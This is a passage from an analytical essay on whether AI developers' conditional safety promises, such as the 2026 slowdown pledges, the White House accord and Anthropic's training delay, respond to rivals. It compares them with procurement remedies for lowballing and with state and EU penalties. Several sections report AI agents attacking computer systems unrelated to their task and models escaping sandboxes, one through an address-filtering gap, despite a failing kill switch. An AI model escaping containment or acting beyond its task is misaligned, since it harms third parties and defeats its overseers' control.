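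Under the version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

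The announcement constrains OpenAI by exposing it to criticism. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a careless company has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition just when its safeguards would otherwise have been hardest to keep. The last condition requires OpenAI only to do better than the careless company, however low that standard is.

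Both developers let the least careful company influence what they do. OpenAI may lower its standard because of one careless rival, and Anthropic does not have to raise its own until every relevant rival has strong measures. In both cases, the developer itself judges what its rivals are doing, and it has a commercial interest in what it concludes.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several developers called for a slower pace on the same day, which allows a rough test of these ideas. If developers had been holding back from stronger promises only because their rivals were, a round of matching promises should have led to stronger ones.

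In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

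He proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first, an unconditional promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. It left the more demanding promise, to slow down, dependent on others. The second step, limits on the rate of AI progress, would need coordination among developers in democratic countries, and the third would need agreements between governments, including China's.

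*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

Musk's post was surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, but he promised nothing specific in it and gave nothing up. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Giving that access takes staff time, reduces a company's secrecy and risks embarrassment, but it doesn't by itself delay a model.

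Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to allow outside assessment. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff for a review, which found that the company was speeding up. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown, and suggests that METR was free to publish unwelcome findings. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. In the race model, revealing a rival's capability makes everyone less careful, so publishing findings like METR's could also do harm. But evaluators can also reveal what precautions a company takes, which players of an assurance game need to know and which the race model leaves out.

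Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This may be the most expensive statement published that Saturday, but it can't have been a response to Amodei's essay, which came out the same day, because Altman made it in an interview on the Friday. OpenAI may also have had financial reasons for the delay.

### The White House accord

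The White House accord on "super intelligence" followed seventeen days later. Five frontier AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. They promised controls, audits and board supervision, which amount to four layers of oversight according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The signatories probably gave up little. Large companies already have boards and internal controls, and an audit does not necessarily slow a company down. Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to the access he had promised evaluators, so the accord may have helped spread that practice.

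The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. On November 30, Amodei was still asking for a federal law with many of the same elements, such as mandatory tests, audits and embedded evaluators. He would have had less reason to ask if voluntary promises from all the main American rivals had been enough to reassure Anthropic.

In an assurance game, where each company is willing to keep a promise if it expects the others to, a joint agreement can help even if nobody enforces it, because signing gives each company more reason to expect the others to comply. But most of the companies that signed the accord could adopt its measures whatever their rivals did. The accord was therefore a poor test of whether they would accept a larger sacrifice if others did the same.

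### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

The second pause came in late September. On September 20 an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's kill switch also failed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models.

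These pauses are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. OpenAI had two similar accidents about a month apart, one before its rivals had publicly promised to slow down and one after, and it paused both times. So it did not need those promises in order to pause, at least when its own security had just failed. The promises may have made the second pause longer or more thorough, but this comparison can't show that.

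The pauses also don't show that OpenAI would accept a delay as a precaution. A company whose model has just escaped may have no safe way to continue, and it would face much more criticism if it tried. Pausing delays training, but continuing could lead to another attack on somebody else's computers.

### Anthropic's delay and its two-week wait

Anthropic's own delay is more interesting because Amodei said that no accident or specific security concern had caused it. On November 30, eleven weeks after his first essay, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. If Anthropic is not satisfied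 with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model "substantial". He argued that the gap between American developers seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese companies is usually six to 12 months at most. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could use up about half of it. However, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

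Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to working on alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, adds that the company is replacing outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. According to Rojas, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending more tests.

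Amodei announced the delay near the end of the month in which training should have started. Unlike with most safety promises, Anthropic had already done part of what it wanted credit for. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't easily tell how much of the delay Anthropic chose and how much it would have needed anyway. The promise will be tested in January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether it has made enough progress, by a standard it has not published.

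Anthropic's other new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He recommends that the law require all developers to wait more than 60 days, over four times as long as Anthropic has committed to.

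The assurance game would predict that gap. A company that loses ground by waiting alone might reasonably wait two weeks by itself and two months if everyone had to. One would also expect the gap from a company that likes to recommend burdensome rules and follow easy ones. The two weeks may be very little burden, since Anthropic can use them for safety tests it would have run anyway. Its next large training run is also delayed until at least January, so the rule may not apply to the resulting model for some time.

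Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and wrote that OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model. Lotz dates that delay to September, after the escape, so OpenAI was describing an existing delay rather than promising a new one to match Anthropic's.

The companies quickly matched one another on evaluators and agreed in public that AI should slow down, but there is much less evidence that they matched one another on actual delays. OpenAI stopped because of accidents, and Anthropic stopped without waiting for a joint agreement. None of the three clauses in Anthropic's appendix clearly required its delay, though the policy allows it to be cautious in other circumstances. In February the company had argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Its behaviour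 in November suggests that it thinks this argument applies only to long pauses, which would make sense if it has a lead but not a large one.

### Commercial motives and the antitrust waiver

Sceptics explain these promises as self-interest. In September Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and a general slowdown tends to suit the company in front. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their talk of a slowdown was either "an election-season psyop" or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

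Employees had already faced similar criticism. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter about pacing AI development, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

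Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver looks even worse to a sceptic. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint decision to delay new models could look very similar to such an agreement. Companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could use that permission to protect their prices or keep out newcomers. Constantin reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver that would require governments only to permit safety talks, not to take part in them. Such a waiver would not help in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

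The request is easier to defend if developers are playing an assurance game, in which each company needs to know what the others will do. A law that makes them afraid to ask can then leave them all with the worse outcome. If they are playing a prisoner's dilemma, talking won't help, and they would need an enforced agreement. A sensible waiver would therefore cover safety standards and ways of checking them, but not prices or release dates for ordinary products. It is harder to say whether it should cover limits on training, because the same decision can both slow dangerous research and hold back a better product.

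Altman gave the simplest reply, that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Both companies have since delayed training without one. Anthropic's delay is the better answer to Sacks, since no accident prompted it and Amodei announced it almost four weeks after the midterm elections. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new law. Companies trying to capture their regulators usually ask for stricter state rules to be blocked and for compliance to shield them from liability.

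This reply doesn't rule out commercial motives, because a policy can benefit both safety and Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous. They may have thought it was small, or expected a reputation for caution to be worth more than six weeks of training.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic stays at the frontier to raise other companies' standards, but this also pushes them to build powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that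 it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also suspects that some recruits may praise Anthropic's responsible practices to fit in. If so, rivals could overestimate how many recruits a safety promise attracts, and so promise more.

### Too many causes at once

Even if one takes the companies at their word, these events can't show that rivals' promises made anyone more careful, because accidents happened throughout the period and would have been a reason to slow down anyway. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a dire warning shortly before the September pledges. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so the first promise was partly a response to an accident.

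Political pressure was also rising. The pledges came 52 days before the midterm elections. Legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. By late November, the balance of power in Washington was about to change and calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects regulation has less to lose by adopting part of it early, whatever its rivals promise.

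Money could have influenced the decisions in either direction. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering on record, and announced the delay eleven days later. The money made it easier to wait, but the company also had new shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI had put off its own listing, so it had less need to impress the stock market that year, but it still had to compete with a richer rival.

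There are too few companies to separate these causes. Perhaps five American developers are at or near the frontier, and all of them saw the same accidents, the same elections and one another's posts. A better test would need a developer that had no recent accident and faced a rival's public refusal to slow down. If the developer kept its waiting period, its promise would look unconditional. If it dropped the waiting period and restored it once the rival changed course, that would be good evidence for the assurance game.

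## Contract designs that penalise lowballing

AI developers decide for themselves whether to keep most of their safety promises. Builders who work for governments are less free to break theirs, because public buyers have long tried to make careless or dishonest bids expensive. The United States, for example, began requiring bonds for federal building projects in 1894.

The right remedy depends on why a bid is too low. A penalty can deter a firm that knows it is underbidding, but an honestly optimistic firm doesn't expect to pay it. Correcting the forecast helps with honest optimism, but a dishonest firm can offset the correction by submitting a lower figure. If the buyer keeps choosing the most mistaken bid, it can change how it selects bids.

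| Design | What the buyer does | Main cause it treats |
|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | Requires a guarantor who pays if the contractor fails | Deliberate underbidding |
| Past-performance scoring | Counts a firm's record when awarding new work | Deliberate underbidding |
| Low-tender rule | Makes a firm justify a suspiciously low price | Selection of the lowest bid |
| Average-bid auction | Gives the job to a bid near the average | Selection of the lowest bid |
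| Reference class forecasting | Adds the usual overrun to the estimate | Honest optimism |
| Cost-plus contract | Pays the actual cost plus a fee | Disputes when the work changes |

The categories overlap. For instance, a guarantor may spot an honest mistake, and a firm that has to justify its price may admit it was bluffing.

### Performance bonds

A contractor buys a performance bond from a surety, usually a subsidiary of an insurance company. If the contractor fails, the surety must finish the job, pay somebody else to finish it or, as a last resort, pay the contractor's client the value of the bond.

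The surety has its own money at stake, so it investigates the contractor first. *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) describes how it examines the firm's finances, experience, management and backlog of other work. The surety then sets a premium, which in the United States is mostly between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the contract amount. Riskier firms pay more and normally add the premium to their bids, so they are less likely to win.

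In principle, this removes the advantage of having little to lose. In the earlier example of a job that costs either 60 or 140, a firm with only 10 to lose could bid 70. A surety that guaranteed the work at that price would lose 60 half the time, so it would need a premium of at least 30. Once the firm has to pay for that risk, it needs a bid of at least 100 to break even, just as its financially sounder rivals do.

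On October 1, 2010, the US government raised the contract value above which federal construction work needs a bond. On the same day, it relaxed its own paperwork checks on small contracts. Giuffrida and Rovigatti separated the effects of the two changes by comparing construction with other services, where the same checks were relaxed but bonds had never been required. They estimated that dropping the bonds worsened performance by 9 per cent on time and 4.2 per cent on cost. Dropping the government's own checks improved both, except in the most competent offices, where it made no clear difference.

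Their later article, *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022), estimates that bonds reduce delays by 10.5 per cent and extra costs by 3.7 per cent. After premiums, the saving is about 4 per cent of the federal construction budget. Both papers use the same rule change, so the second refines the first rather than independently confirming it. The contracts that lost their bonds were also small, since the new threshold was only $150,000.

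Fewer than 1 per cent of federal construction contractors default, so some critics conclude that bonds are an unnecessary expense. Giuffrida and Rovigatti reply that defaults may be rare because sureties keep weak firms out. Their results support this, though they call their evidence on how sureties achieve the improvement suggestive.

Bonds also make renegotiation harder, because the buyer and contractor need the surety's consent to change the terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such veto over changes to Anthropic's safety policy.

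On very large projects, bonds often cover less than the full contract. ENR's *Surety Guarantees* describes a trade-off for buyers between better cover and more competition, since fewer firms can obtain a large bond. The money may also arrive slowly. The National Academies warn owners of transit projects to expect a delay they can't recover, because the surety will investigate the claim before it acts. A surety also needs to know how often similar jobs fail, and nobody has a record for AI safeguards comparable to the one insurers have for road building.

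### Rejecting bids that look too low

Under Article 69 of EU Directive 2014/24, a public buyer must ask a firm to explain a price that appears abnormally low, and may reject the bid if the explanation doesn't account for the price. The buyer must reject a bid that is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law. The directive doesn't define "abnormally low".

This gives a firm with a better method or cheaper materials a chance to say so, but the checks take time and expertise. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) describes the Italian procedure after 2006. A firm had at least 15 days to justify its price in writing, then at least five more to answer the engineers' remarks. The buyer then had to allow at least three days to arrange a meeting. In about a tenth of lowest-price auctions, the buyer rejected the best offer as unreliable.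 Firms that expect such checks will also bid less aggressively, so the buyer loses some of the benefit of competition.

After unreliable contractors repeatedly won with very low bids, Italy first demanded larger deposits from firms that offered unusually big discounts. By 1998 it had settled on the average-bid auction, which uses a formula to reject very low bids automatically.

Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 40 per cent off the buyer's maximum price. The buyer sets aside the top and bottom tenth (the 40 and the 10) and averages the others, which gives 17. It then averages the discounts above 17, still ignoring the 40, which gives 20.7. The firm with the largest discount below 20.7, in this case 20, wins the job. The firms that offered 24 and 40 lose automatically, even if they could have done the work at those prices.

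The formula largely prevents the winner's curse, because the most optimistic bidder can't win. But it also removes most of the reason to compete. Each firm tries to guess what the others will guess. Decarolis shows that, in theory, if all firms bid independently, none will offer a discount and the winner will be random. In practice, discounts in Turin clustered around 18 per cent, because firms could look up past winning discounts.

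Firms can do better by colluding. If the firm that offered a 15 per cent discount persuades those that offered 18, 20 and 24 to offer 10 instead, the cut-off falls from 20.7 to 15.5. That firm then wins, and the buyer pays 85 per cent of its maximum price instead of 80. Prosecutors in Turin accused about 95 firms of forming eight cartels to rig these auctions. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2017) later estimated that the average-bid rule fails to select the lowest bidder about two-thirds of the time.

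An official could treat safety promises the same way, by ignoring the developer with the most optimistic promise and rewarding one with a typical promise. Each developer would then have a reason to promise only as much as it expected its rivals to promise.

### Turin's return to the lowest price

After the scandal, the Municipality of Turin went back to awarding contracts to the lowest acceptable bid in January 2003. The surrounding County of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged both decisions in court, which kept other authorities from copying them until 2006. Decarolis could therefore compare simple public works, mostly road building and repair, in Turin and elsewhere before and after the change.

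| Effect of switching to the lowest price | Municipality | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | 12 to 14 points larger | About 8 points larger |
| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | 4 to 7 points larger | About a third of the municipality's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | 19 to 39 points longer | About a third of the municipality's increase, not statistically significant |
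| Time taken to award the contract | 24 to 34 days longer | 35 to 59 days longer |

The average number of bidders in the municipality's auctions fell from 60 to eight, which makes sense if many earlier bids were submitted only to move the average bid.

In the municipality, extra payments after the award cancelled between a third and a half of the saving, according to the paper's main results, although its abstract puts the loss at half or more. Decarolis estimates that, even after overruns, the switch to lowest-price auctions saved about 8 per cent of the maximum price on a typical project in Turin, or €80,000 to €100,000. The extra checking cost at most about €19,000. These figures don't account for drivers waiting longer for their roads.

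The effect on prices is well established, but the effects on overruns and delays are less certain. Only two authorities made the switch, and the effects on both overruns and delays are no longer statistically significant when Decarolis allows each authority its own trend over time. The data also can't show why performance got worse, and Decarolis leaves open whether the lower bids came from reckless firms, winners who skimped on the work or honest mistakes.

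The county may have had less trouble because it spent longer checking bids. But it also depended more on money from the state and had less to spare for overruns. Contractors gain little by underbidding if the buyer can't afford to pay them more later.

Checking bids is harder for small authorities, which hold few auctions and have few engineers. From November 2008, Italy barred authorities from using average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million. Winning discounts rose from about 16 to 36 per cent at the authorities that had to switch, but contracts took longer to award. Small authorities complained that they couldn't check bids properly, and Milan feared it wouldn't finish its works in time for the 2015 World Expo. In May 2011, Italy allowed average-bid auctions again for contracts up to €5 million. Decarolis recommends sharing engineers and lawyers across many authorities.

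### Scoring firms on their record

Private customers avoid a builder who let them down, but public buyers often can't, because laws against favouritism require them to treat all bidders equally. Until the 1990s US federal buyers ignored a contractor's record when they awarded new work, as Brookings' *Idea to retire inflated performance ratings for contractors* explains.

The best field evidence comes from Acea, a company that supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. In 2007, after several fatal accidents, it wanted its contractors to work more safely. On October 16 its inspectors began scoring electrical worksites on 136 points of safety and quality, such as the condition of machinery. Acea told contractors only that it was modernising its inspections. On December 20 it announced that the scores would help decide who won future contracts.

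Acea planned to score each bidder as 0.75 times its discount plus 0.25 times its reputation index. The index was the weighted share of inspected points the firm had passed in the previous twelve months. A firm with an index of 0.9 could beat one with 0.3 even if its discount was almost 20 percentage points smaller. Acea gave newcomers and firms with fewer than seven recent inspections the average index of the other bidders, so that a lack of history wouldn't exclude them.

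*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) found that Acea's contractors passed about 25 per cent of the points before the announcement and more than 80 per cent before the first scored auction in 2010. The figure later settled at around 90 per cent. Nearly all active contractors improved, and did so fastest on the points that carried the most weight.

Results outside the index improved too, which suggests that last pattern wasn't just contractors learning to please inspectors. Acea's customers had fewer long blackouts, both in absolute terms and compared with customers of other Italian utilities. Leaks from its water network, which wasn't part of the scheme, did not fall relative to other companies. Decarolis and colleagues value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million, and the reduction in fatal accidents at between €3.5 million and €5.3 million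 a year.

On average, Acea paid no more for the work. Prices fell at first, because a firm had to win a contract before it could earn a score, and rose once most firms had good scores. The baseline covers only about nine weeks of inspections, and all the evidence comes from one company. But the change was very large and lasted at least ten years.

The scheme also suggests why firms had been bidding so low. Contractors that bid both before and after the announcement stopped offering suspiciously low prices. They presumably hadn't become much better at estimating costs in a few months, so many of the earlier low bids were probably deliberate gambles on doing poor work. But some of the change could have come about because safer work costs more and firms may check their sums more carefully when more depends on them. Decarolis and colleagues found little sign that the improvement came from bad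 firms leaving the market.

Acea held only 36 auctions under the new formula. A new management team dropped it in 2011 over legal worries, because European rules allow buyers to score the quality of a bid but restrict scoring the bidder. The team kept the inspections and let inspectors stop a job and its payments until the contractor had fixed any serious violation. Compliance stayed high, so withholding payment may work about as well as withholding future contracts.

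Iossa and Latour (2025) report that in Italian public works, firms with higher official scores for legality had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. Well-run firms may both score higher and deliver projects better, so this doesn't show that the ratings changed anyone's behaviour.

Officials who have to keep working with a contractor may inflate its ratings. Acea reduced this risk by choosing both the sites and the inspectors at random. The scorecards for AI developers avoid inflation by using outsiders, but unlike Acea's inspectors, who visited the sites, those outsiders mostly grade what companies publish.

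### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

Inspectors and sureties can judge whether a contractor has kept its promise only if the contract describes the work. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor receives an agreed sum, so it gains by keeping costs down and bears any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the actual costs plus a fee, so the contractor has little reason to economise.

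Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain why buyers use both fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. Writing complete plans is expensive, especially for a complex project, so plans always leave something out. When a problem arises outside the plans, a cost-plus contract adapts easily because the buyer pays for whatever extra work is needed. A fixed-price contract has to be renegotiated, and the two sides waste time and money haggling.

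*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) gives a simple version of the model. Let τ be the probability that the plans cover everything that happens. Let *S* be the saving in construction costs from a fixed price, and *H* the value lost to haggling if the plans prove inadequate. A fixed price is then better when

*S* > (1 − τ) × *H*.

Suppose a fixed price saves $10 million compared with cost-plus, but a gap in the plans would lead to haggling that wastes $40 million. For an ordinary warehouse with a 10 per cent chance of a gap, the expected waste is $4 million, so the fixed price is better by $6 million. For an unusual laboratory with a 60 per cent chance, the expected waste is $24 million, so cost-plus is better by $14 million. The buyer could also pay for more detailed plans, but these cost more when the project is complex.

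Private owners seem to behave as the theory predicts. In Northern California between 1995 and 2000, they negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential building contracts and put only 18 per cent out to open bidding. They negotiated more often when the project was complicated, and tended to choose larger and more experienced builders. Public buyers used competitive bidding for 97 per cent of their building contracts. Bajari and colleagues infer that complex public projects suffer as a result. This is plausible, but they base it on private owners' choices without comparing how the buildings turned out.

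Adapting a contract can be expensive even for routine work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a study of highway paving by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates adaptation costs at about 10 per cent of the winning bid.

A fixed price punishes lowballing only if the work stays the same. A firm that underbids for a clearly specified road has to absorb the loss, unless it can credibly threaten to abandon the job. If the plans are vague, each change gives the firm a chance to recover its loss, so it can safely bid low. Cost-plus contracts don't prevent optimistic estimates either, because a contractor that will recover its costs loses nothing by giving a low estimate. This is one reason buyers who use them care so much about a builder's reputation.

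The US government is moving towards fixed-price contracts. In April 2026 President Trump signed an order that favours "a fixed cost for a well-defined outcome" (White House, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, 2026). Cost-reimbursement contracts become an exception that needs senior approval. A fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), gives research and the early development of major systems as examples of suitable exceptions. Bajari and Tadelis would expect a fixed price to fail in those cases.

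Safety promises divide in a similar way. Anthropic's promise of a report by April 1 resembled a fixed-price contract, because it specified a result. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was closer to cost-plus, because it committed resources, which was reasonable for research whose outcome nobody could specify. But a cost-plus contract needs someone to check the accounts, and nobody at OpenAI had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent.

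### Reference class forecasting

The remaining design, reference class forecasting, changes the estimate before anyone approves the project. A planner finds similar finished projects and works out how far each one overran. The planner then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the corresponding percentage, called an uplift, to the new project's estimate.

Suppose ten comparable railways overran by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 110 per cent, and engineers estimate that a new one will cost £200 million. The planner can use these overruns to set a budget without knowing what will go wrong. Five of the ten overran by 30 per cent or less, so adding 30 per cent to the estimate gives a budget of £260 million and about an even chance of staying within it. For an 80 per cent chance, the uplift is 60 per cent and the budget is £320 million.

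Britain made the method compulsory in 2003 for large public projects, including transport projects above £5 million. Its Department for Transport sets budgets that have an even chance of being exceeded. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change and finished before 2019. Of these, 62 per cent stayed within budget, and the average overrun was 5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier Treasury study.

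The comparison behind this apparent success is weak. Britain had not kept the records of older transport projects, so the 38 per cent comes from a different study of 50 large public projects. Park's sample excludes cancelled projects, which may have included the worst ones, and doesn't count any rise in cost before the design was complete. The average overrun on privately financed projects rose from 1 per cent to 9, although there were only 11 of them in the earlier study and eight in the later one.

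Park also compared Britain with the United States, where planners used computer simulations to set budgets meant to be sufficient 70 per cent of the time. Only 53 per cent of 68 American projects stayed within budget. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70 per cent standard, British projects came in 4.7 per cent under budget on average and American ones 7.7 per cent over. Park reports this difference as statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.032. That figure matches a one-sided test, which covers a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

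Individual forecasts were still poor, as they were in the students' computer exercise. Half of the British projects came in at least 4.8 per cent under budget, but one overran by 176 per cent. A larger budget is also easier to meet, and people may spend spare money because it is there. Overruns can therefore shrink because budgets are more generous, even if projects cost no less.

Experts disagree about whether the method works against deliberate lowballing. Flyvbjerg, who introduced it to transport planning, expects little from it where political pressure is the main problem. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped originate the idea, told Park that it should reduce both deliberate and unintentional error if an independent body does the check, because the forecast is based on past results rather than the promoter's claims. But promoters could still cancel out the uplift by submitting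 a lower initial estimate. The British figures can't settle the disagreement because nobody knows how much of the original error was deliberate.

The wider evidence on reference class forecasting is mostly favourable. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the method often beat conventional forecasts. It performed better when the past projects closely resembled the new one, but a narrower group contains fewer cases, so planners have to balance similarity against sample size. One study in the review found no pressing need for the method in Iceland, where road forecasts were already fairly accurate.

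Denmark had less success with the method. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) describes how the country used it to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner for replacing all its railway signals. The project went to plan at first, but in November 2015 the organisation in charge announced that the work had been harder than expected.

Uplifts can also stop good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank. Uplifts would have prevented some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and would not have improved the economic results overall. A recruit who marked down every developer's promises by the same amount would similarly underrate the most reliable company.

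The reference class for AI safety promises is still tiny. Treating the five dated goals in the earlier comparison like the ten railways would justify no uplift for an even chance of finishing on time, but a 110 per cent uplift for an 80 per cent chance. Five goals from two companies can't support such precise figures. The list also leaves out promises that developers withdrew, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause, just as Park's sample leaves out cancelled projects.

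## Legal and contractual penalties for overpromising on AI safety

A government agency that hires a construction company can protect itself against a broken promise by demanding a bond or withholding payment. But the people who rely on an AI developer's safety promise usually have no contract with the developer, so any penalty has to come mainly from the law. The size of the fine needed to deter a reckless promise depends on how likely the developer thinks the promise is to fail.

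### What it takes to deter a promise

Suppose a safety promise brings a developer $50 million worth of recruits, customers and goodwill, whether or not the developer keeps it. A regulator detects and fines half of all breaches. If the developer privately believes it has a 40 per cent chance of delivering, it has a 60 per cent chance of breaking the promise and a 30 per cent chance of being fined. It would then expect a net loss from the promise if the fine were above about $167 million (50 divided by 0.3). But if the developer sincerely believes it has a 95 per cent chance of delivering, it sees only a 2.5 per cent chance of being fined, and the fine must exceed $2 billion to have the same effect.

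In general, let *B* be the value of the promise, *p* the developer's own estimate of its chance of delivering, and *q* the share of breaches that the regulator punishes. A fine deters the promise only if it is larger than

*B* / (*q* × (1 − *p*)).

| Developer's estimate of its own chance | Fine needed if the regulator punishes half of all breaches | Fine needed if it punishes every breach |
|---|---|---|
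| 0% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 40% | $167 million | $83 million |
| 80% | $500 million | $250 million |
| 95% | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The formula uses the developer's own estimate of its chance of delivering, not the real chance, because only its beliefs affect its decision. Deterring the developer that puts its chance at 95 per cent takes a fine 12 times as large as deterring the one that puts it at 40 per cent, whatever the promise is worth and however often the regulator acts. Fines therefore deter deceivers more readily than optimists. The threat of reputational damage has the same weakness, since an optimist doesn't expect to suffer the damage.

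A fine that fails to prevent an overconfident promise may still make the developer keep it. When the work falls behind, the developer can compare the cost of catching up with the fine it now expects. If the fine is $167 million and the regulator punishes half of all breaches, a developer that would otherwise certainly break its promise can justify spending up to $83 million to keep it. The fine may not have this effect if the developer has a cheaper way out, such as rewriting the promise.

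### Four laws compared

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that give some safety promises legal force.

| Law | Breaking its own framework | Misdescribing its safety | Rewriting the framework first | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | Punishable | Punishable, unless the statement was sincere and reasonable | Lawful, if the company publishes its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
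| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Punishable | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Punishable from January 2028 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| The EU's AI Act | Punishable only if the company also breaches the Act | Punishable if it misleads the regulator | Lawful, but the Act's duties remain | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

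The fines in the three American states apply to large developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In California, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model escaped its developer's control. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, allows only the state's Attorney General to sue a company that breaks its framework.

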